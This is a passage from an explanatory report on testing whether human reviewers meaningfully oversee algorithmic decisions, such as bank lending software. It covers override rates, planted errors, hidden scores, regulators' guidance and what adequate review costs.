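All four kinds of reviewer had the formal power to change the result, so that power can't explain the differences between them. All four also had access to independent information. Allegheny's staff used it, while the hiring manager and Cigna's doctors mostly didn't look at it. The bail judges looked at it, but most drew the wrong conclusions.

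More time probably helps most when reviewers have very little, because they can't use a file they haven't opened. Beyond that, the ability to tell relevant facts from vivid ones seems to matter more, and neither years of service nor willingness to override indicates that ability. Workload and incentives determine which files reviewers open. The hiring manager, with a hundred jobs to fill, had good reason to read the files marked green but none to read those marked red.

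This comparison is suggestive at best. The settings differ in every column and in the task itself, so we can't tell which difference produced the results. If Cigna's doctors had been given ten minutes per claim, they might have reviewed claims carefully, or they might have worked more slowly and still deferred to the list. Only a few of these studies isolate a single cause, as Albright's does for recommendations and the randomised trial does for access to a score.

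The cases also do not show how common each kind of review is, because most organisations have neither opened their reviews to researchers nor had their review data obtained by journalists. Allegheny County shared its data and let researchers watch its staff at work, which an agency with something to hide would be unlikely to do. Cigna's review times became public because journalists obtained them.

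The records also don't show whether the people affected thought the decisions were fair. Many of them never knew there was a reviewer, and when child welfare staff decide not to investigate a family, the family often doesn't learn that anyone reported them.

Even complete records of decisions would not show whether the reviewer had read each file. A bank employee who agrees with the software on 98 files out of 100 may have read all of them and found the software nearly always right, or he may have read only two.

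## How to test whether a reviewer has real control

An employee who agreed with the software on 98 files out of 100 had real control over those decisions if he would have disagreed when a payslip contradicted the score. Ordinary records aren't enough to tell whether he would have, because nobody knows which files contained such a contradiction. To find out, an organisation has to create situations in which a reviewer with real control would act differently from one without it.

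Regulators have begun to ask for proof that human reviewers have real control. In August 2025 the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), asked the tax authority for a plan to meet several conditions, including that selecting a taxpayer as a risk has significant effects only after meaningful human intervention. But there is no agreed way to measure whether intervention is meaningful, and the EDPS says standard metrics are urgently needed.

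### Why the override rate alone fails

The easiest measure is how often the reviewer overrides the software. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests this as a starting point for further investigation. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Whether 95% is too often depends on how often the system is wrong and whether officers departed from it in the right cases.

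The table shows what three reviewers would do with 10,000 files if the bank's software is wrong in 2% of them.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 2% at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Always clicks "confirm" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one both override 2% of decisions. But the random reviewer misses 98% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions, so the final error rate is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392, or 3.92%. The bank would have been better off with the employee who always clicks "confirm", since the error rate would then be 2%. Yet in Colorado an employer could cite the random reviewer's overrides as evidence against the presumption that the software influenced its decisions.

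An override rate of zero is more informative. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing it. The bank needs enough files to draw this conclusion, because with a 2% error rate there is a 13% chance that 100 files contain no errors, but almost no chance that 500 files do. A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining override rates with reviews of individual cases.

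### Planting known errors

A better test is to give the reviewer files in which the software is known to be wrong. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this "mystery shopping". Airport security already does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether he caught them. At the bank, it could work like this:

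1. Staff outside the lending team take closed applications for which they know the right answer. They change what the software read, for example by halving an applicant's income, but leave the payslip as it was.
2. They mix these files into the normal queue, unmarked, along with closed applications that the software got right.
3. They count how many wrong outputs the reviewer changes, which gives his catch rate, and how many right ones he changes, which gives his false alarm rate.
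4. They remove the test files before the bank sends any letters.

Counting changed decisions is important because reviewers who notice an error don't always correct it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including errors the researchers had planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). Even if reviewers like these changed every rating they disagreed with and corrected every error they noticed, the earlier formula implies that they would reduce total errors only where the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

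Suppose the bank's employee catches 10 of 50 planted errors. His estimated catch rate is 20%, but he might have done better or worse with another 50. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 11% to 33%. So the test is precise enough to show that he misses most errors of this kind, but not to compare him reliably with a colleague who caught 14. The bank would need about 250 planted errors to estimate his catch rate to within five percentage points.

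His false alarm rate, meaning how often he overturns correct decisions, matters just as much. If the software is wrong 2% of the time and he catches 20% of its errors, he does more good than harm only if he overturns fewer than about 4 in 1,000 correct decisions. To learn whether his review is fair, the bank also has to compare his catch rates for different groups of applicants. If he caught 7 of 25 errors affecting one group and 3 of 25 affecting another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

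Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of errors four points off but only 29% of those two points off, and a bank will tend to plant mistakes it has already thought of. People are also more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. This is strong evidence that wrong advice misleads experts, but reviewers may behave differently when one file in fifty contains an error than when almost a third do.

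### Hiding the recommendation

The bank can also choose some files at random and hide the score until the employee has recorded his decision. If he agrees with the software on 96% of these files and on 98% of the files where he sees the score, he would mostly agree with it without seeing the score. If he agrees on only 70% when he can't see it, the score is changing his decision in about 28 files out of 100.

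That shows influence, which isn't always bad, since an employee who defers to a correct score makes a better decision. So the bank also needs to know the right answer for some of the files. The employee's recorded judgment may also not be his own. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI were fired for using AI to do the grading.

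For systems that select people for investigation, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm didn't select. Reviewers then can't assume that something is wrong with everyone they see.

### Review time and file length

The bank's computers can record how long each file was open. At 250 words a minute, the employee needs eight minutes just to read a 2,000-word file. A median of 40 seconds would show that he isn't reading whole files. Spending the same time on a two-page file as on a thirty-page one would also be suspicious.

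Long reviews are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that the evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias. Faster review can also be just as accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen design helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, with no meaningful effect on accuracy.

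It may be more useful to record which documents the reviewer opened. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which the reviewer never looked up such a line. People are less reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents writing code. They did plenty of testing, but not the particular check that could have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A bank therefore can't rely on activity logs or on asking the employee whether he feels sure.

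### What happens to staff who disagree

Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. Their handbook said the system recorded every change, and according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer also warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

An organisation can look for such pressure in its own records by checking how often managers reverse overrides, how many extra steps an override takes, and whether staff who override more get worse appraisals or smaller bonuses. That last comparison should allow for the quality of the overrides, because someone who often overrides correct outputs may deserve a poor appraisal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements and requiring reviewers to give reasons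 for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which removes one incentive to agree.

Testing reviewers can change how they behave. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring may make them less willing to question an algorithm. But in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who had reason to care how they looked to others followed AI advice 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the advice was 85% accurate, and the answers they kept instead were right only about 25% of the time. A reviewer who knows that his employer counts overrides might also override some decisions just for show.

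### Changes to the review process

Several recent experiments tested whether reviewers do better if they record a judgment before seeing the AI's. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who judged first were less likely to repeat misleading AI advice. Those who saw misleading advice first did worse than people without AI.

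*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* shows the drawback of judging first. Participants decided whether faces matched, and in one condition saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Overall, they did no better than people who saw the advice in the usual way. Judging first therefore makes most sense where following bad advice is the main danger. It also takes more work, because reviewers have to assess every file themselves.

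Prompts that slow people down require fewer resources, but the evidence for them is mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that made people think before accepting an AI's plan for a writing task. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions judged its output more accurately, but the advantage was not consistent once the researchers accounted for differences between participants.

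What the screen shows also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, showing people its evidence, reasoning and verdict cut their odds of a correct answer by more than half compared with no help. Showing only the verdict, or leaving the verdict out, had no statistically significant effect. Explanations may therefore make an error more persuasive. Software can also withhold its advice when its confidence is low. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives.

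Recent evidence on training is more limited, but the EDPS cites older research in which letting people experience a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. Telling reviewers the true error rate may also help. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% were, and 29 of 40 reviews checked nothing. When the reviewers were given the true figure, all 40 reviews checked something. Warning them to treat the 3% as unverified didn't fix the problem, as 26 of 40 reviews repeated the warning and then checked nothing. Researchers would need to repeat this with people, but a bank can easily avoid overstating the software's accuracy to its staff.

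A second reviewer helps only if he catches different errors. If two employees each catch 20% of errors independently, and the bank acts on either one's objection, together they catch 36%. If both miss the same errors, together they still catch only 20%. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, likewise notes that settling disagreements between an AI and human readers can correct the AI's errors only where the readers don't share them. A second reviewer also raises false alarms from 5% for each employee to nearly 10% for the pair, and the bank pays for two reviews.

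### The Supervisor's recommendations

The EDPS combines several of these measures in its 2025 guidance:

- Organisations should give reviewers stable working conditions and enough time, and shouldn't make them scapegoats when the system fails.
- Training should cover how the system works, examples of its failures, how to intervene, and whether wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals do more harm.
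- Designers should make decisions explainable and build screens that encourage critical thinking.
- External auditors should regularly check how far reviewers depend on the system, and whether they should judge before seeing its output.
- A second person should review critical decisions, and simulated anomalies should test reviewers' attention.
- Organisations should publish the results of tests of their oversight and collect feedback from the people affected.

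The EDPS admits that explanations can increase overreliance, and it doesn't think one model of oversight suits every system. It would reject some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, rather than add a reviewer.

### Objections from Dutch organisations

When the Dutch regulator consulted on its guidance, some of the public bodies, companies and researchers who responded said that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the algorithm in terms people understand (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025). This objection is serious when reviewers have to judge the algorithm's reasoning, but weaker when they can check the result against other evidence. For example, they can see that the software misread a payslip without knowing how it weighs income. Planting errors in the cases they review would show how often they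 catch such mistakes.

Others doubted they could make outside developers build what reviewers need. A bank that buys its software may be unable to hide the score or add a button for recording disagreement. It could make these features a condition of buying, but a small lender has little bargaining power.

Respondents also warned that individual reviewers could end up taking the blame for the organisation's wider choices. Tests could make this worse if a bank used a 20% catch rate to discipline the employee. If his colleagues score about the same, the task is more likely to be at fault, and the person who designed the process should answer for it. Some respondents argued that an algorithm shouldn't give reviewers a finished decision, and that people should be involved earlier.

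### What adequate review costs

Suppose an employee needs 20 minutes to decide a loan application from scratch and 15 minutes to review the software's decision properly. For 1,000 applications, deciding from scratch takes 333 hours and reviewing takes 250, so the software saves a quarter of the time. If the employee has to record his own judgment first, the software saves no time, and the bank has to justify using it by better decisions. Glancing at each application for 40 seconds takes only 11 hours, and most of the promised efficiency comes from reviewing this way.

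The same trade-off appears in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of a four-question test taken by 40 students, or 7.5 seconds per answer.

Reviewing a decision properly can take much less work than making it afresh if the answer is easy to verify. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, reviewers with AI help worked faster than those without it and still caught most of the AI's mistakes. But people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. So reviewers may be most likely to skip careful review when it takes the most work.

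*READY or Not* (2026) proposes that organisations measure the reviewer's success rate instead of assuming it, and report it with the workload and cost. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Reviewing a sample, or only appeals

In the 11 hours it takes to glance at 1,000 files, the bank could review 44 properly. That sample would be poor at finding rare errors. If 2% of the files had errors, there would be a 41% chance that the sample included none of them. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, while keeping the sample representative of different groups. It also warns that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened and doesn't help people whose files nobody picked. Legally, the decisions on those files would be solely automated.

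Checking only the cases that software flags has a similar weakness. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food benefit payments in the United States. If reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by checking flagged cases alone, and 24 reached it when they added ordinary review, which can find errors the AI missed.

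Review on appeal costs less because the bank looks again only at decisions that someone disputes. But many people don't suspect that a decision was automated. In a Dutch survey reported in PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, only 39% thought an algorithm was probably behind repeated rejections by large employers. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't show that the system makes few mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends also checking how accessible the appeal procedure is, how often appeals succeed, and whether a different person decides them.

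In the earlier lending example, the bank refused 620 people, 140 of whom would have repaid. If 5% of those 140 and 5% of the rest appealed, the bank would review 31 files, and at most 7 of the 140 would get their loans. The bank could find some of the others by sampling the refusals that weren't appealed. An employee would need about 33 hours to decide 100 of these afresh, without seeing the scores. About 23 of the 100 applicants would have repaid, though the employee would recognise only some of them.
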